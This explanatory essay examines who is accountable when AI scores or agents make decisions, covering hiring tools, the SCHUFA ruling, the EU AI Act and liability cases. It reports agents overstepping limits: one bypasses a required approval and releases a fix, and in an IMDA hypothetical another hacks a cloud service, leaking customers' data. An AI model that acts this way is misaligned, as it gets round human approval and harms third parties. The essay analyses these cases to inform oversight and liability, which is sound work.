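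Suppose Herbert is choosing between two job candidates. Abigail has managed a large team, and April speaks a language that the company needs. After considering everything, Herbert could conclude that he may reasonably hire either. But a tool that scores candidates has to rank one first, say Abigail with 81 points and April with 80. To do that, it has to weigh language skills against management experience. In a trained model, that weighting may not be something anyone chose, so the ranking may not reflect anyone's decision.

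Showing Herbert the tool's reasons does not solve this. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear because the banana is creamy. Creaminess counts in the banana's favour, but the planner cannot provide a reason why it should outweigh the pear's sweetness. This hardly matters for fruit, but a doctor who has to tell a patient why someone else got the organ needs more than one fact in the other person's favour. Kozlovski allows that such an explanation may be enough to rule out bad reasons, which helps with accountability, but not to justify the choice or make it the doctor's own.

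There are several possible replies, which Kozlovski leaves to future research to develop:

- Make the standard more precise. A manager could decide beforehand that languages count double. This is somewhat arbitrary, but April would know who decided it.
- Let a person commit. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that when the reasons run out, people can create a new reason by committing themselves to one option. Herbert could commit the company to becoming more international, and hire April on that basis.
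- Have the system abstain. It would report that the reasons do not separate April from Abigail and leave the choice to Herbert. If most cases were like this, the tool would not save much work.

Abstaining seems best for close decisions about people, provided the company monitors the results. A reviewer's prejudices can have the most influence on close decisions, and Herbert could "commit" to the white candidate every time.

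Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's paper suggests a further reply. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result, because she knew she was relying on chance. Similarly, a manager could knowingly let the software break ties and answer for that policy. But the manager has to know that these are ties. Scores of 81 and 80 on a screen suggest that Abigail is better, and a manager who believes this has not knowingly left the choice to chance.

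### A record for one decision

A company can turn these conditions into a short record that it keeps for each decision. Suppose Herbert has to approve the hiring agent's rejections before they go out. The record for April might look like this:

| Entry | April's application |
|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The head of recruitment, on Monday: "invite twenty suitable applicants by Friday" |
| Who granted which permissions? | The IT manager: read the whole applicant database, including home addresses, and send letters after Herbert's approval |
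| What did the system recommend? | Rejection. It ranked April 214th of the 300 applicants who met the requirements, after looking up their commutes |
| What did the person see? | April's name, the word "reject" and a green tick, for eight seconds. Herbert did not open her application |
| What did the person change? | Nothing |
| Who could stop it? | Herbert could hold back this letter. Only the operations director could suspend the agent |

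April would now know whom to ask about the goal, the permissions and the approval. The record also suggests that Herbert's approval was not much of a decision, since he had the authority to refuse but almost no information.

The tracing condition requires one more entry, naming whoever read the provider's list of known failures and accepted the risk. The company should check that it can fill in this entry before the agent starts work.

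Most of this is easy to record, because the goal and the permissions are the same for all 900 applicants. The entry about what Herbert saw is the weakest, because software can record what was on his screen but not what he understood. If his manager starts to judge him by how many seconds he keeps each application open, he may leave applications open while he does something else. The company should also record what the agent did, such as looking up addresses, and not rely on the agent's explanation of why it did so.

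### Identifiers and delegation

The entry about permissions is useful only if someone can prove who granted them. When the hiring agent contacts another company's system, the request may show only that some software sent it.

In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving individual instances of AI systems identifiers that could link to information such as past incidents. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending existing website login standards to include proof of delegation. One digital credential would identify the user and another the agent. A third would state what the user allows the agent to do, and a website could verify it before acting on a request. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies a similar idea to shopping, using signed "mandates" to record what a customer authorised.

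With such a credential, the head of recruitment could let the agent read applications and send up to twenty invitations until Friday. If the agent tried to delete old records, the database would reject the request. A check like this might also have helped in the Hugging Face incident, where one agent acted on an approval that another agent had no authority to give.

But the credential would not have stopped the agent from ranking by commute, because it had permission to read the applications. A signature also doesn't show that the signer understood what they were allowing. People who click "allow all" to get rid of a pop-up will probably do the same for an agent.

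Agents may also find a way around the check. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a real case in which an agent had fixed a bug and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a workaround and released the fix without him. Identifiers might at least help show afterwards whose agent it was, though a system that identifies every agent could also let companies track what each agent's user does online.

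### When a score is already the decision

Courts cannot always rely on a company's own account of who decided. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what it knew about her, it gave her the score and a rough explanation of how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

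The dispute was about Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are based on explicit consent, necessary for a contract or authorised by law. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the court had never interpreted the article before.

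If the law treated only the lender as making a decision, people like OQ could be left without an explanation of their score. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score's logic because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain the logic because it did not know it. The German court that referred the case pointed this out, and the CJEU agreed. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the CJEU's warning that treating the score as merely "a preparatory act" would risk circumventing Article 22.

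The court therefore read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, as Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* explains. The calculation was automated, and it affected people significantly because a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court concluded that producing a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. National Law Review's *CJEU Rules GDPR Prohibition on Automated Decision-Making Applies to Credit Scoring* notes that the EU court left the German court to determine whether German law contained a valid exception.

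After this ruling, if the bank almost always follows the score, SCHUFA can legally count as having made a decision, whoever signs the letter. The bank may have made one too, since a single refusal can involve two legal decisions.

The reasoning could apply to hiring. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that on the day of the ruling, the city's data protection commissioner discussed its implications for AI and compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for others. If a provider scored April and Herbert's company nearly always rejected people with low scores, the provider might owe her the explanation that Herbert cannot give. If the company ran the tool itself, whether the decision was "solely" automated would depend on how much of a part Herbert played. Guidelines from European data protection authorities require more than a token gesture from the reviewer, who must have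 the authority and competence to change the result.

The test has a weakness, because Herbert might read every application carefully and still agree with a good tool in almost all cases. A company could also lower the rate of agreement by having him overturn a few recommendations at random. A record of what he saw would be better evidence of whether he decided anything.

### What the EU AI Act requires

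The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Some systems that only prepare an assessment are exempt, but not those that profile people, such as tools that rank applicants.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | Provider | The system can automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation |
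| 14, human oversight | Mainly the provider | Reviewers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system |
| 26, use | Deployer | Oversight by people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer keeps the logs under its control for at least six months and tells people like April that it uses the system |

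These duties cover much of April's record. Herbert's company would have to give the job to someone who is allowed to say no. Article 86 would also let April ask the company to explain the system's role and the main elements of its decision.

The Act does less to establish whether anyone used these powers. It requires logs to identify the people who checked a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people generally have to confirm a match. A hiring system's logs could meet Article 12 without showing that Herbert ever looked at April's application. The Act also doesn't specify how much time he should have, although "support" arguably includes time. If April complained after seven months, the company might already have deleted the logs.

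She would also have to wait until 2 December 2027, because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for hiring systems from their original date of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

### Who has to pay

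Liability law has easily handled companies that simply blame their software. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It wrongly told him he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days, and the airline refused to pay. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts that Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The phrase "separate legal entity" came from the tribunal's summary of what the airline's argument amounted to, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission".

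In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's information accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts. The case was easy in one respect, because a single company was responsible for everything on the site.

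The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue the manufacturer. It covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants have to show that a defect caused their damage, but not that anyone was at fault. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They also have to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, so the maker of Matthias's lift could not escape liability just by saying that the lift had learned its behaviour.

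April would still get no compensation for her rejection under this directive, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination by itself.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped April more. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of a claim it would make easier. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after seeing no prospect of agreement. In the EU, April could still use existing law on ethnic discrimination. If she showed facts that suggested discrimination, the employer would have to prove there had been none.

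Liability is harder to assign when an agent involves several companies. In January 2026, Singapore's digital minister said it was "too early" to decide how to assign liability for an agent's mistakes, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*. IMDA then convened more than 20 people from the country's legal community and published their discussions in May. Most of them thought existing law could deal with many cases, but they expected claimants to have great difficulty proving what went wrong.

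In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court had to decide whose knowledge counts when software makes a contract. A glitch had led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The losing side wanted to cancel the trades, and its case depended on whether the other side had known about the mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, and upheld the trades. A dissenting judge asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the price. The majority's approach works well for a program that always follows its instructions, but it is harder to apply to an agent that makes choices its programmer never considered.

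IMDA's main example is an invented user called Alice. She tells her agent to ask her before taking any high-impact action, and later tells it to sign her up for a popular class at midnight. The cloud service that stores her details is down for maintenance. The agent notes that it would normally consult Alice, but she is asleep and the class may fill up. So it hacks the cloud service, leaking other customers' data.

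The group considered what each party could control. The model's developer could train it to follow instructions and refuse illegal actions. The company that sold the agent could test it and build in ways for people to oversee it. Alice could give clear instructions, as she did, and watch it work. But having to watch it at midnight would make it much less useful to her. The group thought it possible that everyone had taken reasonable care and the hack had happened anyway.

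Whether anyone would then be liable depends partly on how broadly the harm is described, as it does with moral blame. Negligence law requires only that a defendant could have foreseen the type of harm. A company whose trading agent steals from other accounts could have foreseen financial losses, even if not the theft. It seems much harder to foresee that an agent asked to book a class would resort to hacking. Some members replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who deploys or uses them accepts the risk. That argument could make Alice liable for almost anything her agent does.

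Some members favoured strict liability because victims would not have to find out whose mistake it was. Others worried that careful companies would pay just as much as careless ones, and that users would take less care. One compromise would limit strict liability to particular high-risk uses. The group also discussed making one company pay the victims first and then recover money from the others. This would spare the cloud service's customers the argument about who did what, but the company that paid would still need good records of instructions, permissions and safeguards to recover any of its money.
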